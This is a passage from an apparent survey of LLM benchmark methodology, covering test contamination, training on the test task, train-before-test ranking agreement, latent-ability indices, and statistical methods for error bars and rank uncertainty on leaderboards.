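Without the training data, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs of contamination, such as whether a model can complete a test item from its first half, or whether it does much better on old items than on new ones of the same difficulty. These checks miss a lot. In their study of how to rig a benchmark, Gordienko and colleagues note that researchers have documented such practices among leading models, but that the extent in any particular suite is hard to verify because the companies keep their training data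 secret. So nobody outside those companies knows how much contamination affects the rankings of late 2026.

In the same study, a typical model would have to train on many leaked datasets to reach first place, but a model near the top would need only a few. Of the 22 models compared on MMLU's 57 subjects, two besides the leader could rank first by plain mean after training on at most five subjects. None besides the leader could by mean win rate. The calculation favors contaminated models, since it assumes that training on the leaked subjects doesn't lower their other scores.

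### Training on the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without using any test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. The developers of some Qwen models mixed instructions and answers into the text the models first learned from. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of the training text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose the mixture of training text by checking which ones led to good benchmark scores. These practices aren't cheating, and they may make a model more useful.

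To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older and newer models:

1. They took 56 base models, which have had no separate training as chatbots, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They estimated how much computing had gone into training each one.
2. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, because technical reports began to mention such preparation around then.
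3. They estimated how far the newer models were ahead of older ones with the same training compute.
4. They gave every model the same extra training and repeated the comparison. For MMLU, the extra training used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice datasets. For GSM8K, it used about 600,000 mathematics problems.

The estimate in step 3 comes from fitting this formula to the scores:

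accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the chance level, C is the training compute, c is the point below which models score at chance, and α is how fast accuracy rises above that point. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

At equal compute, newer models beat older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. After the extra training, the gap on each dataset was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained a lot from this training and newer ones much less, as one would expect if the newer models had already had such training.

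This result doesn't rule out contamination, so the team changed the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the prompt doesn't list the options. The software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the answer. In MMLU, the prompt normally lists the options and the model answers with a letter.

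| Dataset | Gap, cloze format | Gap, options listed | Gap, options listed, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice tests, not more knowledgeable. They were clearly ahead only when the prompt listed the options, although the questions and correct answers were the same in both formats. If they had memorised the answers, they should have been ahead in both. If they had memorised only the letter of each correct option, the older models shouldn't have been able to catch up by practising on different questions, but they did.

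The conclusion is less clear for GSM8K, where models write out their answers and the team had no second format to compare. A model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may simply be better at mathematics. Older models could acquire the same ability with a little extra training, but as released, the newer ones still give users better answers. Practising a test's format can also raise a score, but only practising the skill itself is likely to help users.

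Practice can also make one family of models look better than another. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, and Pythia did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families improved with compute in much the same way.

These findings cast doubt on an assumption in Gordienko and colleagues' calculation, that training on one dataset doesn't change scores on others. Training on the extra questions for MMLU also raised older models' scores on ARC and HellaSwag. One kind of preparation may therefore be enough to raise scores across a suite of ten multiple-choice datasets, however the scores are combined.

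### The same practice before every test

If unequal practice causes much of the disagreement between datasets, giving the models equal practice should make the datasets' rankings more alike. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) tested this with 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families. The 24 datasets covered language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine.

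The team first tested every model as released. They then fine-tuned each model on a dataset's own training portion, which contains no test items, and tested it on that dataset. They started from the original model for each dataset, which produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models. They trained each model for five passes through the training examples at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. The fine-tuning adjusted only a small number of added weights, which reduced the computation needed.

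For every pair of datasets, they calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the models.

| Rankings compared | Average tau, as released | Average tau, after practice |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of datasets | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Language understanding datasets with each other | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The two mathematics datasets | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open with the other 23 datasets | 0.23 | 0.74 |

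Agreement improved with practice for 274 of the 276 pairs of datasets. A tau of 0.52 means that two datasets rank about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders, and a tau of 0.76 means about 12%, so practice removed roughly half of the disagreement. The mathematics results are particularly hard to explain by differences in the models' strengths, because before practice two mathematics datasets agreed hardly better than two datasets picked at random.

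Chance doesn't explain much of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues counted two models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, average agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

Evidence from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of an ordinary text, suggests that fine-tuning does not create the agreement, for example by making all models more alike. The team measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, research abstracts and forum questions from 2025, which the models could not have seen. For base models, the perplexity ranking before any fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with the dataset rankings after fine-tuning. So the order seen after fine-tuning was largely there beforehand, but the usual tests had partly hidden it. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51, probably because that training raises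 benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

The choice of datasets may have helped the method a little. The team dropped five datasets because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve on them with practice, and the method works badly in such cases. They dropped another because its ranking of the released models ran opposite to almost all the others. Keeping it would have made the released models' rankings look even less consistent, so dropping it didn't favour their conclusion.

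### Principal components of a score table

Kendall's tau compares two datasets at a time. Principal component analysis looks at the whole table of scores and asks how few numbers per model would be enough to reproduce most of it. Here is an invented table:

| Model | Reading | Science | Mathematics | Average | Reading minus mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 75 | 67 | 75 | +16 |
| B | 57 | 65 | 73 | 65 | −16 |
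| C | 47 | 55 | 63 | 55 | −16 |
| D | 53 | 45 | 37 | 45 | +16 |

The datasets disagree. Model A is best at reading and science, but B is best at mathematics, and D beats C only at reading.

The first principal component is the weighted sum of a model's three scores that varies most between models, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. In this table the three weights are equal, so the component ranks the models by their average score. Every dataset has a mean of 60, and the squared distances of the 12 scores from 60 add up to 2,012, which is the total variation. If we replace each model's three scores with their average (75, 75, 75 for A, and so on), the squared distances add up to 1,500. The first component accounts for 1,500 / 2,012, or about 75%, of the variation.

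The second component is the weighted sum that has the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first. Here it is the difference between reading and mathematics, and captures the remaining 25% of the variance. We can reproduce the table exactly from the values of both components.

The analysis doesn't show why the second component exists. Models B and C may be better suited to mathematics, or their developers may have trained them on more of it. But suppose we train all four models on the tasks, and the difference between each model's reading and mathematics scores shrinks from 16 points to 4 while its average stays the same. The first component then captures 98% of the variation, and all three datasets rank the models A, B, C, D.

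Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this. The first component captured 70% of the variation between the models as released and 86% after practice, or 93% after practice for the Qwen models alone. A model's score on this component also rose with its training compute. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang (2026) says that data quality and design choices probably contribute too, and calls the nature of this common factor an open question.

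Such high percentages depend partly on which models are in the table. Among the models whose compute could be calculated, the largest used almost 6,000 times as much as the smallest, and a gap that wide shows up on nearly any test. Epoch AI similarly points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that span long periods look more alike. The choice of models can't explain the rise from 70% to 86%, because the models were the same before and after practice. But among five leading models of similar strength, the first component would probably capture much less.

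A strong first component also doesn't mean that models can do everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. The correlations won't show that all models are poor at a task, or that nobody has tested it.

### Which models and tasks this covers

Of the 24 datasets in Train-before-Test, 22 only require the model to assign probabilities to given answers, mostly in multiple-choice questions. The other two, GSM8K and NQ-Open, require it to write an answer. None of the 24 involves summaries or very long texts. The team left out seven other datasets with written answers because they were expensive to run and too hard for the smallest models. The striking change on NQ-Open suggests that the method isn't limited to multiple choice, but one dataset is weak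 evidence.

The models are also small, and they don't include the leading commercial ones. Outsiders can't always fine-tune a commercial model, and many newer benchmarks have no training set. In HELM Long Context, only the two Llama models have published weights, so nobody outside the companies could easily fine-tune all 11 models in the same way. For open models, the main obstacle is cost, and Zhang leaves open whether fewer training steps or better-chosen examples would give similar results.

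Most importantly, the method measures what Zhang and colleagues call potential, meaning how well a model does after training for a task. This is the right measure for a hospital that plans to fine-tune an open model on its own records. For someone who will use a chatbot as it is, the models' unequal practice still matters, because a model that needs 50,000 examples before it can answer medical questions well is worse for that person than one that already can.

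### One ability for each model

Latent-ability models start from the same idea of a common factor, but they can use scores from models that took different tests. They assume that each model has an ability C that nobody can observe directly. Each dataset has a difficulty D and a slope α, and together these give the expected score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's ability equals the dataset's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If the slope is steep, scores rise from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of ability.

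*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates GPT-4o's ability at 1.77. WinoGrande, a dataset about what pronouns refer to, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so GPT-4o's expected score on it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.77)) = 1 / 1.17, or about 85%. The last column of the table applies the formula to an invented dataset with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Ability | WinoGrande | Invented hard dataset |
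|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

The same difference in ability produces a gap of 8 points on the easy dataset and 60 on the hard one. A plain mean would count a point on each dataset equally, whereas the formula accounts for how little room GPT-4o had left to improve on WinoGrande.

Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores a full table would contain. A program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on the benchmarks of both. The scale is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every ability and difficulty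 wouldn't change any expected score, so the team fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

This method handles missing scores better than averaging a model's available scores, because a model gets no advantage from skipping a hard benchmark. But as long as all slopes are positive, the formula gives the model with the higher ability a higher expected score on every dataset. Any real difference in strengths is counted as error, along with the effects of unequal practice and chance.

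### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known application of this method is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. A single score has no meaning by itself, but a gain of 10 points is supposed to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

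The index shares some weaknesses with simpler rules. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's score can change slightly when other models or benchmarks are added. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The basic formula also doesn't account for chance levels or label errors.

Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are. It sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively, so the capability gap between open and closed models may be larger than the gap in their index scores.

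Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such optimisation by estimating each model's ability twice. One estimate used 9 recent benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published results, and the other used 10 on which none had. Estimated abilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's estimated rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large, so the result wasn't statistically significant.

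This is weak evidence that practice doesn't matter. If all developers prepare for the same popular benchmarks, every model's scores on them rise, and the formula can account for this by rating those benchmarks as easier. The test would then probably find little difference in ability. Preparation for a type of task would also help on benchmarks that developers never report. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing models with different amounts of practice and then giving them all more practice.

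### What remains after the general factor

If we predict each language model's results from a single ability score, the prediction errors can show where datasets really disagree. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a benchmark that includes images, several Claude models did worse than expected and Gemini models did better.

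Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern with principal components. The first component captured about half of the variation in the index's data, and all its weights were positive, so it works much like a general average. These are the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Carry out office tasks as an agent | 0.42 |
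| OSUniverse | Operate a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Play a factory-building game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model with a high value on the "Claudiness" component is better at working as an agent, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The name comes from the five models with the highest values, which were all Claude models. GPT-5 had the lowest value.

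This second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. The analysis also filled in many missing scores with values from similar models, which could make a pattern look stronger than it is. But the component fits what Anthropic was known to be working on, and the separate errors on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench also support it.

Epoch AI describes two reasons why a general factor could dominate. In a "deep" world, one ability drives performance on all tasks, and developers can improve only that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

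Claudiness is compatible with the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, even though that experiment may seem to favour the deep world because a little practice removed so much of the difference between models. Models could share a common potential that depends mostly on scale, while developers decide which parts of it to bring out. Claudiness would then be a large-scale case of unequal practice, and might shrink if every developer trained on the same agent tasks. It might also persist, since learning to operate a computer is much harder than learning the format of a multiple-choice test.

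### Keeping several dimensions

The alternative is to score each model on several abilities from the start. Statistical analysis alone doesn't settle how many there should be. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' scores, while Ilić found one. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) therefore takes its dimensions from psychology instead of extracting them from the scores.

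*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced the method. The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had a language model rate each question's demands on 18 scales, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. People checked a sample of the ratings. Most scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. On the scales for academic knowledge, level 1 corresponds to primary school and level 5 to graduate study.

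A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, provided that the questions demand no more on any other scale. A model with a 5 for logical reasoning and a 3 for knowledge of the natural sciences would probably do well on logic puzzles and badly on graduate chemistry, even if both datasets are described as tests of reasoning. With ADeLe, researchers can explain a disagreement between datasets by what their questions demand, and predict how a model will do on a new dataset once its questions are rated. ADeLe's predictions for individual questions were about as good as other methods' or better, and they held up particularly well on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

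The ratings showed that many benchmarks for "reasoning" also require a lot of specialised knowledge, or leave out parts of the reasoning they are meant to test. The main advantage of larger models was their knowledge, while models that reason at length before answering were better at logic and at understanding other people's thoughts.

Adding a new model to ADeLe doesn't change the other models' profiles, which is an advantage over the Epoch Capabilities Index. But ADeLe assigns each question to its most demanding scale, so it can attribute a failure to the wrong ability. If a question requires level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in physics, a model that is excellent at mathematics but very poor at physics will fail it, and ADeLe will count the failure against the model's mathematics. The first version also has no questions rated above level 5, so it can't measure the strongest models precisely.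 It tests only text, without tools, so it couldn't have measured most of Claudiness, which concerns agents and images.

ADeLe doesn't separate a model's general ability from its practice with a benchmark's format either. A model that has seen thousands of questions in that format will get more of them right, and its profile will then show higher abilities on the scales those questions test.

### When one number is enough

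If a single factor explains most of the differences between models, one number is a reasonable summary for some purposes, such as tracking progress over several years or judging whether an open model is worth fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a few datasets would be enough for choosing a model to fine-tune, since the rankings after practice agree so well across datasets.

If several abilities matter, a single score can mislead anyone who needs a particular ability. A company choosing a coding agent should care more about Claudiness than about the general factor. Epoch AI partly allows for this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155, for example, is better at mathematics than at most other things.

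HELM Long Context shows that a strong general factor may not determine the order of models with similar overall performance. If we standardise its five columns, the first principal component, which serves as the general factor, captures about 75% of the variation and weights all five datasets similarly. The 11 models range from −3.3 to 3.2 on this component. GPT-4.1 is clearly first, but GPT-4.1 mini, Palmyra, Flash and Maverick all fall between 1.20 and 1.26. The second component mainly contrasts retrieval with multiple choice and summarisation. It captures only 13% of the variation, and with so few models it could easily be noise. But Palmyra's advantage over the other three is its retrieval score, which we can't see from its position on the general factor.

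## When is a gap between two aggregate scores real?

A gap between two aggregate scores is real if it would probably appear again when the test is repeated, so whether it is real depends on what the repeat would change. In HELM Long Context, GPT-4.1 would very likely keep its lead on new questions from the same five datasets, but five datasets are too few to show that it would also lead on others. The order of the next four models is unreliable even for new questions from the same datasets.

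### Four sources of uncertainty

| Source | What a repeat would change | In the usual error bar? |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Other questions from the same dataset | Yes |
| Output | Another answer from the model to the same question | Yes, but not separately |
| Prompt | Another wording, order of options or way of reading off the answer | No |
| Datasets | Other datasets in the suite | No |

Many leaderboards, including HELM Long Context, publish no error bars. The usual error bar treats the items as a random sample from a large pool of similar items. It also includes the randomness in the model's output, because a lucky answer adds to the spread of the scores just as an easy question does. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that measured how much of the variation came from the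 prompt.

Some teams run the same questions several times and report the spread of the results as an error bar, which measures only the randomness in the model's output. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises this practice because most readers want to know about a model's ability, not just its performance on those particular questions. Such an error bar would be enough for something like a driving theory test with a published list of questions.

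### The standard error of an accuracy

An accuracy is the mean of *n* scores, each 0 or 1. If the model's true accuracy is *p*, a single score has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, and dividing a sum by *n* divides its variance by n², so the mean has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

standard error of an accuracy = √(p(1 − p) / n)

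The same reasoning gives the standard error of a plain mean over *D* datasets:

standard error of the mean = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_D²) / D

Each dataset in HELM Long Context has 100 items, and three of the five columns contain right-or-wrong scores. These are the standard errors for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Dataset | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.85 | 0.036 |
| HotPotQA | 0.55 | 0.050 |
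| Multiple choice | 0.87 | 0.034 |

Together they give Flash's mean a standard error of √(0.036² + 0.050² + 0.034²) / 5, or about 0.014. The other two columns give partial credit, so we can't work out their spread from the published averages. But scores between 0 and 1 can't vary more than right-or-wrong scores with the same mean, so the standard error for all five columns is at most 0.018.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Even with the lower figure, Flash's interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.55, while the scores in second to fifth place are all within 0.011 of each other.

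To compare two models, we need the standard error of the difference. If we treat their scores as independent, it is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). GPT-4.1 mini leads Llama 4 Maverick by about 0.01 with a standard error of 0.020, so a gap this large would be unsurprising between two equally good models. GPT-4.1 leads GPT-4.1 mini by 0.058, which is 3.1 standard errors, or 2.4 if we assume the largest possible variation in the other two columns. That lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions.

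All this assumes that the items are independent, which they often aren't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a dataset with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get all its questions wrong. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of items from the same passage:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + sum over pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) / n²)

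Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two items from the same passage, s̄ is the mean score, and each pair counts twice, once in each order. If scores within a passage tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive. On DROP, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the ordinary one. If several multiple-choice questions in HELM Long Context are about the same novel, its standard errors are also too small.

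### Comparing models item by item

Two models usually find the same questions hard. If a sample happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference on each item first:

variance of the difference = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance) / n

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items, and the published averages don't reveal it. On SQuAD, for instance, Flash answered 85 of the 100 questions correctly and Palmyra 78. Many patterns of answers would produce these totals, including the following three:

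| Both right | Only Flash | Only Palmyra | Neither | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 7 | 0 | 15 | 0.026 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 0.035 | 2.0 |
| 63 | 22 | 15 | 0 | 0.060 | 1.2 |

The gap is seven points in every row, but it is clear evidence of a difference in the top row and weak evidence in the bottom one. The leaderboard's table doesn't show which row is closest to the truth, but Stanford CRFM publishes all the models' responses, so anyone could download them and run the paired comparison.

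Without the models' responses, we can estimate the paired standard error of a difference using Wang's rule of thumb. Across many model pairs and datasets scored for correctness, it is usually about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. That is about 0.014 for Flash and the models ranked near it, so two of them would have to be nearly 0.03 apart for the gap to be significant. Pairing is therefore unlikely to show which model is second.

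More items would help, but it would take a lot of them. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired difference on one item / gap²

Wang's rule gives a variance of about p(1 − p), so detecting a three-point gap on one dataset at 85% accuracy takes about 1,100 items. Miller also recommends at least 1,000, but the example behind this figure mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 where its assumptions give 1/12. Correcting this lowers the result from 969 items to about 730. The recommendation is still reasonable, because the example also assumes no randomness in the models' answers. Detecting a gap of 0.011 in the HELM Long Context mean would take roughly 1,300 items per dataset instead of 100.

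### When the model answers differently each time

We can reduce the randomness in the output by asking every question several times and averaging the scores. How much this helps depends on how the variance divides:

variance of a score = variance between items + average variance within an item

Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The choice of questions then contributes 1/12 to the variance, and randomness in the model's answers contributes 1/6. In Miller's calculation, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition cannot cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

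For paired comparisons, Wang found that randomness in the output is typically the larger part of the noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models have to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if we ask each question once and ignore the pairing. If we use the pairing and average each model's repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs on AIME 2025 and another benchmark can also vary more than the formula for an accuracy predicts, especially when the models work as agents.

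Averaging treats inconsistency as noise, but for many users it is a fault in the model. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks come in families of four close variants. Each model attempted every task six times, and the team calculated two scores:

- The *single-try accuracy* is the share of all attempts that were right.
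- The *consistency score* is the chance that 16 attempts, four at each task in a family, are all right.

Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 attempts at a family of tasks right. Its single-try accuracy is 96%, but its consistency score is 33%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts at the task with the mistake, and only five of them exclude the wrong attempt.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged only 86% for consistency. Gaps between models grew too:

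| Model | Single try | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (±1.5) | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% (±1.7) | 80.5% (±6.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% (±2.6) | 63.0% (±7.6) |

A wider gap isn't always more certain, because the error bars can grow with it. Both grew here, but if we treat the scores as independent, Astra's lead over Carbon goes from within the margin of error on a single try to outside it for consistency. The percentages don't describe everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed. About half of the lost consistency came from tasks that a model failed on every attempt, so randomness doesn't explain all of it.

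### Changing the prompt

Models can also change places when only the presentation of the questions changes. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 open models on MMLU in different formats. They moved the options around, replaced the letters A to D with other symbols and read off the answer in three ways:

- *Symbol scoring* shows the model all the options and picks the letter to which it assigns the highest probability.
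- *Hybrid scoring* also shows all the options, but compares the probabilities of their full text, adjusted for length.
- *Cloze scoring* leaves the list of options out of the prompt, as ARC and HellaSwag normally do.

Models moved by up to eight places in the rankings. For example, Yi-6B ranked third with the usual letters and symbol scoring, but seventh or eighth with rare symbols or cloze scoring. Most of these tests used all 14,042 questions, so a small sample can't explain the changes in rank.

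The team tested random shuffling on only three subjects, after rewriting options whose meaning depends on their position, such as "all of the above". Yi-6B fell from third to ninth and Llama 2 13B Chat rose from ninth to fifth, while the top two models kept their places. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.56. The paper calls this a rescaled tau, but the ordinary tau calculated from its accuracies is 0.56. These changes in rank are less informative than the others because many of the models scored within a few points of each other and chance affects scores more when there are fewer questions.

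The models date from 2023 and most were small, so recent ones may be less sensitive. In Messing's own experiment on MMLU, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompts, and the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. The effect can still matter in a large test, because it doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. With 100 items, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 points, much larger than the 1.4-point difference between prompts. With all of MMLU's questions, the standard error is only 0.3 points, so the choice of prompt matters more than the choice of questions, and an error bar that reflects only the questions can be misleadingly narrow.

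When a language model grades a task, the choice of grader can matter far more than the prompt. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance.

### Would the gap hold on other datasets?

So far, we have treated the five datasets as fixed. But if we want to know whether GPT-4.1 is better than GPT-4.1 mini at long texts in general, the datasets are themselves a sample, and the sample size is five no matter how many items we test in each.

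The simplest approach is to treat the difference on each dataset as one observation. GPT-4.1 leads mini by 0.06 on SQuAD, 0.06 on HotPotQA, 0.15 on multiple choice, 0.014 on summarisation and 0.006 on retrieval. The mean is 0.058 and the standard deviation 0.057, so the standard error is 0.057 / √5, or 0.026. The mean lead is 2.3 standard errors, which is below the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level. The threshold is that high because the standard deviation is uncertain when estimated from five observations. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.013 to 0.129.

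GPT-4.1 can thus beat mini on every dataset without the results showing that it would win on average over similar datasets. Counting wins doesn't solve the problem either, because if two models are equally good, there is a 1 in 16 (6.25%) chance that one of them wins on all five datasets, which is above the 5% significance level.

The calculation is rough. Some of the variation in the gaps comes from the metrics, since ROUGE-L differences are always small. But the datasets aren't a random sample, so the true uncertainty may well be greater.

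### Bootstrapping

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Applied to datasets, it works like this:

1. Draw five datasets at random from the five in the suite, allowing repeats. One draw might be SQuAD, SQuAD, HotPotQA, retrieval and retrieval.
2. Calculate every model's mean over the draw and rank the models.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often each result occurs.

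Sampling five datasets with replacement from the suite's five gives only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible draws, so we can check them all. GPT-4.1 comes first in about 99% of them. Mini, second in the published table, beats fifth-placed Maverick in 68%.

The 99% figure is too optimistic. Mini scores below GPT-4.1 on all five datasets, so no bootstrap sample can put it ahead, whereas the standard-error calculation allowed for that possibility. The bootstrap can only resample the datasets it has, and five are too few to represent the rest.

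Resampling works better on items than on datasets because there are many more items. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) keep the datasets fixed and resample the items within each one. They recalculate each dataset's accuracy and the overall mean after every draw, and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. They applied this to 16 image models on 19 datasets, using simulated answers that matched the published accuracies. The best two models averaged 68.0% and 67.6%, and the interval for their difference ran from −0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Because that interval includes zero, first place was uncertain even with 711 to 73,728 items per dataset. Resampling the datasets first and then the items within each one covers the uncertainty from both the choice of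 datasets and the choice of items.

### A multilevel model

Longjohn and colleagues also describe a multilevel model, which assumes that a model's accuracies on different datasets are related:

1. On each dataset, the model has an unknown true accuracy θ. The number of correct answers out of *N* follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin.
2. The model's values of θ come from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β), the model's typical accuracy.
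3. α and β have their own starting distributions, which express what we believe before seeing any scores.
4. A program draws thousands of combinations of θ, α and β that fit the scores. The average of the θ values in each combination gives a range for the aggregate score.

For given values of α and β, the estimated accuracy on a dataset is:

(α + number correct) / (α + β + N)

Suppose α is 15 and β is 5, so that Flash's typical accuracy is 75%. Its estimate for HotPotQA rises from 0.55 to (15 + 55) / (20 + 100) = 0.58, and its estimate for SQuAD falls from 0.85 to 0.83. The correction is larger for datasets with fewer items, where chance affects the score more.

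The model can also predict a score on a new dataset by drawing another θ from the beta distribution. Five datasets are too few to estimate α and β well, so the prediction will be imprecise or depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Only three of the five columns in HELM Long Context are counts of correct answers, so the other two would need a different formula.

An example from Longjohn and colleagues shows how starting assumptions can influence the result. System B is truly 2.5 points better than system A on one of three datasets and equal on the others. The item bootstrap can't rule out that the systems are equally good, while the multilevel model indicates that B is better. But most of the evidence for B came from the model's starting assumptions, which set typical accuracy at 52.5% for B and 50% for A and carried as much weight as 4,000 items. The dataset on which the systems differ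 has only 200 items.

### From scores to ranks

A leaderboard with 11 models involves 55 pairwise comparisons. If all the models were equally good, two or three of those gaps would pass the 5% threshold by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing the items. The simplest correction divides 5% by 55, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.3. GPT-4.1's lead over mini is 3.1 standard errors without pairing, which just misses the corrected threshold, but it would probably pass with pairing.

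Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, turn such comparisons into a range of possible places for each model:

best possible place = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

worst possible place = number of models − number that are significantly worse

One study ranked 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. Treating each answer as a separate observation gave 570,000 observations per model, so even tiny gaps were statistically significant and each model's range of plausible ranks narrowed to a single place. Treating each subject as one observation made the ranges wider, and they overlapped. For example, three different models could have been fourth.

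They also treated each prompt as one observation, and the models' ranks were again almost certain. This held with only 57 prompts, so the number of observations didn't cause the difference. The ranks depended more on the subject than on the wording of the prompt. MMLU's subjects all share one format, so ranks in a mixed suite of five datasets are probably even less certain.

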